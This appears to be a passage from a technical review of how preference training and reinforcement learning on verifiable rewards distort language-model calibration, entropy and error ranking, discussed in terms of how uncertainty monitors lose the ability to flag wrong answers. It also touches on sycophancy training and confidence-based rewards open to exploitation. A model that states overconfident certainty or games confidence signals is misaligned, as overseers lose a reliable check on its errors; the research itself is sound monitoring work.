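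Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that the collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct. They tested four models, one trained with RLHF and three with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the ECE on held-out questions before and after two repairs. The repairs were temperature scaling, which flattens all the probabilities by one fitted amount, and further training on 3,000 questions paired with their correct answers.

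| Model | After preference training | With temperature scaling | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Further training also raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. The repairs did not always transfer to a different question set, where the fitted temperature reduced Olmo's ECE only from 0.133 to 0.116, while further training reduced it to 0.023. Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and mention that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. The figures therefore show how large the error can be, but are little evidence of how common it is. Xiao and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether the signal still separated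 errors from correct answers.

### The first reports

Xiao and colleagues credit the first observation of this effect to OpenAI's work on GPT-4, but *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already reported it. In that paper, a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very miscalibrated, though setting the temperature to 2.5 on every test largely fixed this. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

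The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that a single temperature can fully undo the change if the reward gap between any two answers is proportional to the gap in their original log probabilities. In that case, training only exaggerates preferences the model already had. Otherwise, a single temperature leaves some errors in place.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) brought the effect to wide attention with two calibration plots, which compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence closely matched accuracy before post-training but not afterwards. The comparison covered one model and all of its post-training, so it could not isolate the role of preference rewards.

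### Reward models and hedged wording

Training on preferences also changes what models write about their own certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored different ways of expressing certainty. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. If a plain and a hedged version of an answer differed by the average gap of 5.9 points, training to the optimum at $\beta = 1$ would multiply the odds of the plain version over the hedged one by about 360. Raising the temperature, the usual fix for overconfident token probabilities, did not stop language models from preferring emphatic wording to hedges.

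In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had published versions of two models, from before and after preference training, answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference training and were concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards.

To find out why, they tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They attached a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in the rating, the reward models favoured the copy with the high rating. This is reasonable for good answers, but they did the same for bad ones. When the worse answer had a high rating and the better one had a low rating, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings.

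Leng and colleagues then trained models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table averages their results for Llama3-8B over six question sets, with the model answering without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Plain PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
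| PPO-M (repaired reward model) | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C (adjusted reward) | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Plain PPO lowered Llama's ECE in nine of Leng and colleagues' twelve comparisons, although they write that it made calibration worse. The comparisons cover six question sets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Llama already stated about 94% confidence on average before PPO, so its confidence had little room to rise, while its accuracy improved. For Mistral-7B answering directly, ECE rose on five of the six sets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

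The third row is more worrying for a monitor because the AUROC dropped almost to chance. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the ordinary reward model scored the stated number along with the answer. On grade-school math problems, the model was right 10.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence on every problem would get the same ECE and AUROC.

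Both repairs keep the requests for confidence and change the reward. PPO-M trains the reward model further so that it prefers high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score with a formula:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point below average, stating 90% confidence lowers the score by another 0.8 points, while stating 10% raises it by 0.8.

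Both methods lowered the ECE with little loss in conversation quality. On a standard benchmark, PPO-M scored 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87, against 8.00 for plain PPO. But neither method uses correct answers during training. They teach the model to be confident when the reward model gives a high score, which helps a monitor only to the extent that high-scoring responses are correct. The gains in ranking were therefore small or absent. On a set of science questions, PPO-M reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.097 to 0.011, but its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, which is close to the result for the flat model described earlier.

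### Asking a trained model how sure it is

For a time, verbalized confidence looked like a way around the damage to token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) compared the two signals in five models trained with human feedback. Most of the companies behind these models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one instead. For verbalized confidence, they tried several prompts, including one that asked for four guesses with a probability for each.

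Besides ECE, they measured a system's accuracy on the questions it answers as it abstains on more of them. The area under this accuracy curve, here called selective accuracy, depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so it is not an AUROC. The table compares the sampled confidence with the four-guess prompt on about 1,000 science questions.

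| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in all five models, but in four of them it was worse for deciding which questions to answer. On TruthfulQA, where models often repeat the same misconception in every sample, stated confidence had the higher selective accuracy in four of the five models.

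Results from newer models give less support to the idea that asking a model for its confidence is enough. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, and ran the tuned version with and without the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant messages.

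The base models had an average ECE of 0.062, measured on the probabilities of the answer letters. Instruction tuning added 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from post-training. The effect varied widely between models. With the chat template, ECE was 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.421 for the smallest Gemma. Because post-training combines several methods, this comparison doesn't show how much of the increase is due to preference rewards. The same is true of the rise in confident errors that Huang and colleagues measured after instruction tuning.

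When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, the average ECE of the tuned models in chat format was 0.61, compared with 0.22 for the letter probabilities. This does not directly contradict Tian and colleagues, because the models had to rate all four options, one at a time, and three of the four are always wrong. Even so, confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was far higher however the researchers asked.

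The main experiment tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the assistant's version, depending on how they asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8 to 22 points. The gap also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would have raised confidence in the user's version instead.

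Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for a confidence rating. This requires no retraining, but two features of the experiment make the size of the benefit uncertain. In the multiple-choice test, the model would not have chosen most of the answers attributed to it. The percentage prompts also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so they differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer.

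An operator who adopts this method has to set a new threshold, because a shift of 16 to 27 points would make the old one reject many more answers. It is less clear whether the method also helps separate right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers report ECE, the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) and raw confidence, all of which can improve when a model becomes less confident about everything.

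### A test of sycophancy training

If rewards for pleasing people cause overconfidence, a reward for agreeing with false statements should cause a lot of it. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. During training, a user proposed a wrong answer to a trivia question. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user and earned 0.2 for doing neither, with up to 0.5 extra for words such as "definitely". Controls included the unmodified model and a copy trained on the correct answers.

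On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE was 0.097 for the unmodified model, 0.099 for the copy trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the copy trained to agree. The ECE of the copy trained to agree was 0.006 higher than the unmodified model's, which suggests worse calibration, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance 38% of the time ($p = 0.38$). Despite the paper's title, the experiment found no collapse and did not establish any harm to calibration.

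The test behind this null result would almost certainly have detected an increase in ECE like the 0.131 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning, because the 95% confidence interval for each ECE was about 0.05 wide. It could easily have missed an increase of 0.02. The training may also have been too weak to change the model much. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, and Sahoo does not report how often it agreed with false statements afterwards. The result is therefore better evidence about this training run than about sycophancy in general.

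Sahoo also tried to recalibrate all three models with matrix scaling, which recombines the log probabilities of the four options using a fitted matrix and can change which option has the highest probability. With 200 labelled questions for fitting and 800 for testing, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 in the model trained to agree and from 0.101 to 0.060 in the unmodified model. The model trained on correct answers ended at 0.037. Sahoo interprets the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. However, that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and the unmodified model, which never received the reward, had the highest ECE of the three after scaling.

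## Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Human raters tend to prefer confident answers, and preference training passes this preference on to the model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes this influence because an automatic check scores only the final answer. Even so, token entropy drops steeply early in training, on wrong answers as well as right ones, so a monitor that uses an entropy threshold chosen before training soon misses too many errors. The evidence is more mixed on whether uncertainty still ranks wrong answers above right ones, and depends on the signal, the task and which answers are compared.

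### From a group of answers to an update

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, often eight. Answer $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

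Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If only two are right, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. The formula does not use the model's probabilities, so the advantage, like the reward, does not depend on how confident the model was.

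When all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Momentum for Reasoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this zero-advantage collapse. The paper focuses on wasted computation, but the collapse also affects monitors. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time and the right answer otherwise. All eight attempts then fail with probability $0.95^8 = 0.66$, so the question usually does nothing to correct the error. If the model is right half the time, all eight rewards agree in fewer than 1% of groups. GRPO therefore learns mostly from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This can lower a monitor's catch rate, as in the earlier example where training corrected only uncertain errors.

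### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how one small training step changes entropy. For a step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\ln \pi(a),\, A(a)\right),$$

where $a$ ranges over the options open to the model at that point, and $\pi(a)$ and $A(a)$ are an option's probability and advantage. This version holds for the natural policy gradient, an idealized update that changes each option's log odds in proportion to its advantage. For the ordinary policy gradient, $\pi(a)A(a)$ takes the place of $A(a)$. Either way, entropy falls when the likely options are also the ones that earn the reward.

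Take a question with two possible answers, and let the model give the right one a probability of 0.8. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.2 for the right answer and −0.8 for the wrong one. The covariance is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times \ln 0.2 = 0.22,$$

so entropy falls. If the right answer starts at 0.2 instead, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises at first. It peaks when the two answers are equally likely and falls from then on.

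The first situation is more common than the second for a competent model. Cui and colleagues found that in a training run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier questions. By this account, a model whose probabilities already track correctness well loses entropy fastest.

Entropy also falls on wrong answers, because the network uses the same weights for every question. It computes token probabilities before anyone checks the answer, and a general tendency to boost the most likely token carries over to questions where that token is wrong. The derivation omits this effect because it assumes separate parameters for each context.

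Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty. Entropy fell to nearly zero. On average, 73% of the loss came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, along with 76% of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy $R$ followed entropy $H$ closely along a fitted curve,

$$R = -a e^{H} + b,$$

which puts a ceiling of $b - a$ on accuracy once entropy runs out. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. For the operator of an entropy monitor, this means that even a short training run can make the old threshold obsolete. Cui and colleagues add that other groups have seen different entropy patterns with other models and data, so the curve may not be universal.

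A tiny minority of tokens causes most of the entropy loss. The average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Penalizing changes to the model's probabilities on such tokens, a method called KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times as high as in the plain GRPO run. It also raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. So a model can learn to answer correctly without losing nearly all its entropy.

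Entropy also falls for reasons other than the reward. GRPO clips its updates, so once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed training with random rewards, where the reward has no average effect on entropy. The limit on increases still lowered entropy, and the limit on decreases raised it. Developers who use the same data and reward but different limits could therefore end up with models of very different entropy. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall to continued training on tokens in right answers that the model has already mastered, and found that entropy rose once training skipped them. This fits Cui and colleagues' formula, because these tokens have both a high probability and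 a positive advantage.

Low entropy alone does not show that training has gone wrong. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, compared with 77.2% for the best method. In the same comparison, accuracy under a method designed to preserve entropy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reviews many other remedies for entropy collapse. These remedies aim to keep a model exploring new solutions, which does not guarantee that entropy still separates errors from correct answers.

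### Confidence before and after GRPO

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured confidence directly in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with extended reasoning turned off. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A monitor that flags answers with confidence below 0.9 would have flagged many before training and few afterwards.

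This confidence is a form of sequence probability. The reported figures are almost certainly normalized for length, although the printed formula just multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. Without normalization, a 1,000-token solution could reach 0.88 only if its token probabilities averaged about 0.9999.

Ma and colleagues also report that "positive calibration error" rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure works like ECE but counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. They attribute these figures to AIME 2024 in the text, but their detailed results for that benchmark show 0.431 and 0.505. The 0.312 and 0.362 figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives such averages for sequence probability and for stated confidence, a number the model writes after its answer.

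| Signal | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Sequence probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

(Two entries differ from the paper's own summary, which gives an ECE of 0.248 and an AUROC of 0.796 for sequence probability. Neither matches the average of the five results behind it.)

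ECE fell for both signals, mainly because accuracy rose so much. Only the positive calibration error of sequence probability got worse. It is reported as 0.362, above the ECE of 0.263, although by definition it cannot exceed ECE. The calculation may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins rather than by all answers. If so, the overconfident bins became more overconfident, but overconfidence across all answers may have shrunk.

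For a monitor, the AUROC column matters more. The AUROC of sequence probability fell slightly on four of the five benchmarks. The AUROC of stated confidence fell on all five and ended near chance, where changing the threshold would not make it useful. But rewarding correct answers does not always damage a monitor's ranking. On three code-writing benchmarks, GRPO raised AUROC from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821.

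### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), splits each response in two. The tokens of the solution earn the usual reward for correctness. The tokens of the stated confidence $c$ earn a reward of their own,

$$R_c = -\left|\,c - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\bar R + \tfrac{1}{2}R\right)\right|,$$

where $R$ is 1 or 0 for this answer and $\bar R$ is the share of right answers in its group. The algorithm computes a separate advantage for each part, so a badly chosen number does not count against a good solution.

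DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. The paper's headline comparison is with the model's stated confidence before any of this training, which had an ECE of 0.435. Stated confidence after plain GRPO is a fairer baseline, and DCPO's ECE is still much lower than its 0.372. The ranking improved even more. On AIME 2024, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.914, compared with 0.556 after GRPO, though the test has only 30 problems. When the researchers stopped separating the two objectives, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

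The confidence reward penalizes absolute error, which violates an assumption of the paper's theorem. The theorem assumes a proper scoring rule, meaning a reward whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose six of eight answers to a question are right. The target for $c$ is then 0.875 on a right answer and 0.375 on a wrong one. If the model cannot tell whether its answer is right, its best choice is the median target, 0.875, although only 75% of the answers are right. A squared penalty would make 0.75 the best choice. The low ECE suggests that this flaw did little harm in practice.

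Ma and colleagues also trained a separate small neural network to predict whether the GRPO model's answers were correct, using the model's most likely tokens at each step and their log probabilities. The network's AUROC was only 0.575, compared with 0.749 for the same model's plain sequence probability. They conclude that RLVR distorts the model's internal representation. But the network had no access to activations, so this result is weak evidence about whether a new probe would work.

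### Does the reward force a model to be overconfident?

Ma and colleagues offer two proofs that overconfidence is built into RLVR. The first, about the best possible outcome of training, concludes that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This does not follow, because expected accuracy on a question is the total probability of all correct responses. A model that splits its probability evenly between two correct solutions has an expected accuracy of 1, as does a model that always writes the same one. They acknowledge in their appendix that every mixture of correct responses is optimal.

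An optimal model can still vary its solutions, which keeps token entropy above zero. But if a question has only one right answer, all the solutions must end in it, so semantic entropy over final answers must be zero. The model would not be overconfident on those questions, because it would be certain and always right. The risk of overconfidence is on questions that training did not cover or did not solve.

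The training algorithm can cause a collapse onto one solution even when the objective does not force it. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and errors make up the other 0.2. Both solutions have an advantage of 0.2. According to Cui and colleagues, the ordinary policy gradient changes an option's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) in proportion to its probability times its advantage. That is 0.12 for the first solution and 0.04 for the second, so the first becomes even more likely relative to the second, although both are equally good. Under the natural gradient, both logits change by the same amount, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays at three to one.

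The second proof holds that raising accuracy and improving calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Let $p$ be accuracy, $c$ the mean confidence and $\ell(c, p)$ the calibration loss. Since training changes both quantities, the gradient of the loss has two terms:

$$\nabla \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\nabla c + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}\,\nabla p.$$

The proof keeps only the first term, which treats accuracy as fixed even though training raises it. With the second term and a squared loss $(c-p)^2$, the conflict disappears. A step along the natural gradient that raises accuracy by one point raises mean confidence by $\Delta$ points, where $\Delta$ is the average confidence on right answers minus the average confidence on wrong ones. $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy never widens. For example, a model with 60% accuracy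 that is 95% confident in right answers and 82.5% confident in wrong ones has a mean confidence of 90%, which is 30 points too high. If it shifts enough probability towards right answers to reach 70% accuracy, mean confidence rises to 91.25% and the excess shrinks to about 21 points.

This argument and the proof it corrects both treat the confidence attached to each response as fixed, but it changed in the AIME 2024 run. Before training, the variance of 0.006 at 27.5% accuracy meant that $\Delta$ was at most about 0.17. With fixed confidences, the 15-point rise in accuracy that followed would have added less than three points of confidence, but confidence rose by about ten. Most of the increase came from the model assigning higher probabilities to its responses, as the falling entropy also suggests, and neither proof covers that change.

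### A wider gap and a worse ranking

Wang and colleagues, who found that right answers ranked less reliably above wrong ones as accuracy rose, trace the problem to the arithmetic of GRPO. Let $s_i$ be the average log probability per token of answer $i$. For a fixed group of answers, and without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO follows the gradient of

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\, s_i = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i\ \text{right}} \; \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} (s_i - s_j).$$

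GRPO widens the total gap in log probability between right and wrong answers, but AUROC depends only on how many of those gaps are positive. If three pairs each have a gap of 0.1, the ranking is perfect. If the gaps are 2, −0.1 and −0.1, two of the three pairs are in the wrong order and AUROC falls to 0.33. GRPO's objective is higher for the second set because its average gap is 0.6 instead of 0.1.

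Wang and colleagues prove that this linear objective is inconsistent for AUROC, meaning that a model can improve its score on the objective without limit and never improve its ranking. This result allows ranking to get worse but does not imply that it will. They attribute the decline to GRPO overfitting easy examples and sharpening the whole distribution, which makes wrong answers more probable along with right ones.

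Calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO) replaces GRPO's linear objective with a logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-t/\tau})$ for a gap $t$, where $\tau$ is 0.5 or 0.6. Widening a gap reduces this loss less when the gap is already large. At $\tau = 0.5$, widening a gap from 2 to 3 reduces the loss by only 0.016, while turning a gap of −0.1 into 0.1 reduces it by 0.2. Under GRPO, the first change improves the objective five times as much as the second. CAPO's updates therefore concentrate on pairs that are in the wrong order or close to it.

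The logistic loss guarantees only that a model approaching the lowest possible loss also approaches the best possible ranking. Short of that limit, a lower loss can still go with a worse ranking. In the example above, at $\tau = 0.5$, the perfectly ranked set has a total loss of 1.79 and the badly ranked set has 1.61, so CAPO's loss is also lower for the worse ranking. The evidence for CAPO therefore has to come from its results.

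Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 mathematics models. On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.63 after GRPO and 0.78 after CAPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model had 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after CAPO. CAPO improved ranking on all six test sets, with accuracy close to GRPO's or better. When the system chose among 16 answers by their combined probability, accuracy on the two AIME sets rose by five percentage points for each model, or three more problems out of 60.

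CAPO could have a drawback for monitoring because it ignores some confident errors, namely wrong answers to which the original model gave a very high probability. It does this to keep training stable, on the theory that the reasoning in these answers is nearly correct. Without this filter and a matching one for improbable right answers, entropy rose slowly and accuracy stalled.

These AUROC figures cover only rankings of answers to the same question. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question score 0.99 and 0.98, and those to another score 0.70 and 0.60. The ranking within each question is perfect, but the wrong answer at 0.98 outranks the right one at 0.70, so the AUROC over all four answers is only 0.75. Wang and colleagues also have some evidence on the harder task of ranking answers across questions. When each model could abstain below a confidence threshold shared by all questions,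 CAPO was more accurate than GRPO at the same coverage.

The difference may also help explain why Ma and colleagues found such a small loss for sequence probability. Their AUROC compares answers to different questions, and easy questions still tend to get more confident answers than hard ones after training. The two studies used different models and data, so this is only a possibility.

### Entropy where the reasoning turns

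Averaging over a whole solution can hide what happens at the few points that decide its outcome. Chen and colleagues studied "critical tokens", the 5% to 10% of tokens that are among the most uncertain in a response and have changed substantially in probability since training began. Average entropy at these tokens started at about 1.6 in both right and wrong responses. It fell in both, but faster in wrong responses, where it ended lower. By late in training, a monitor that read entropy at these tokens would tend to assign more confidence to wrong responses than to right ones.

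This goes further than a loss of scale, because lowering the threshold would not help a monitor whose signal is reversed. It agrees with *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, which found an AUROC of 0.308 for peak token entropy in a reasoning model. But the finding concerns group averages, which can cross even when individual responses overlap heavily. The groups also change during training. Once a model has mastered the easier problems, its remaining errors come from harder ones, so the curve for wrong responses does not follow the same questions throughout.

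Chen and colleagues respond by rewarding higher entropy at critical tokens when a response is wrong and lower entropy when it is right. They add a second reward for reasoning that makes a right answer more probable. With both rewards, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model averaged 55.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. They took the GRPO figure from earlier work, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

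### Evidence in the other direction

Models that reason at length often state their confidence better than non-reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families on six sets of questions. Each model worked out an answer, reflected on how sure it was and chose one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure, including AUROC. The table shows two pairs of models on general trivia and on a set of unambiguous factual questions, with the non-reasoning model first.

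| Models | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | Trivia | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | Factual | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | Trivia | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | Factual | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |

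On the factual questions, the reasoning models were less accurate but ranked their answers better, so higher accuracy does not explain the improvement. All three exceptions involved AUROC on multiple-choice questions, two of them in mathematics. For instance, GLM-Z1 scored 0.633 on one mathematics set, compared with 0.681 for GLM-4.

Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' more accurate confidence to the reasoning itself. Confidence became more accurate as a chain of reasoning went on, and less accurate when they removed the passages in which a model tried alternatives or backtracked. Non-reasoning models also improved after seeing examples of such reasoning. The study does not test what RLVR does to a given model, because the models in each pair differ in more than one stage of training. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, learned by imitating another model's solutions. The findings do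 suggest a reason for the poor stated confidence in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where the model had its long reasoning mode switched off. An operator could let a reasoning model reason about its confidence before stating a number, then choose a threshold for the new scores.

Sampling-based confidence is open to doubt for a different reason, since it does not always start out too high. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated.

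They attribute this to the pretraining loss, which penalizes base models for assigning low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its leading answer and is right only 60% of the time in such cases. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from those answers, and training should find such a simple improvement. But to do this, the model has to predict roughly how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. That is plausible for a trivia question but not for a problem it hasn't worked through yet. Rewarding correctness doesn't create the same incentive, so this argument gives no reason to expect calibration after RLVR.

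The results mostly fit. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, and base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The direct before-and-after comparison involves preference training, not RLVR. A Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after learning from example responses but became badly calibrated after direct preference optimization.

But the base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, though it often led the others only narrowly. If that answer is right 95% of the time and averages 70% of the samples, confidence is 25 points too low, and training that concentrates the samples on it would improve calibration until its share passed 95%. The same training would worsen the calibration of a model that starts out overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues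 measured calibration, not ranking, so their results don't show whether a monitor could still identify the 5% of questions on which the leading answer is wrong. As the samples converge, fewer of those errors would come with any disagreement among the samples.

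## Rewarding a model for being confident

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a correct answer or a set of tests for every training question. People have to supply these, but may not have them for the hardest problems. Confident answers tend to be right more often than hesitant ones, so several research groups have rewarded confidence instead of checking answers. Training then directly increases the quantity that an uncertainty monitor measures, and lower entropy, a side effect when the reward was correctness, becomes the goal. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

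### Rewards that need no labels

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue the rewards that researchers have built from a model's own outputs. Four of them matter most here: negative token entropy, self-certainty, sequence probability and majority vote. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$, $H_t$ the entropy of that distribution, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The first three rewards are

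$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad r_{\text{probability}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Majority vote samples several responses to the same question. It gives a reward of 1 to each response that ends in the most common answer and 0 to the others.

Each of these rewards corresponds to a monitor. The entropy and probability rewards use the same quantities as a token-entropy or sequence-probability monitor, though some methods use the average log probability per token instead of the product of probabilities. Majority vote rewards agreement between samples, which semantic entropy also measures. One variant rewards each response by the fraction of samples that share its meaning, which is $n_c/N$ in the formula for discrete semantic entropy.

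Self-certainty is similar to negative entropy, but the two can rank the same distributions differently. Self-certainty averages log probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so it depends heavily on how small the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. In a vocabulary of four tokens, if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If two tokens have 0.4999 each and the others 0.0001 each, the entropy rises to 0.70, but self-certainty also rises, to 3.57. A model can therefore earn a high self-certainty reward while its probability is still split between two options.

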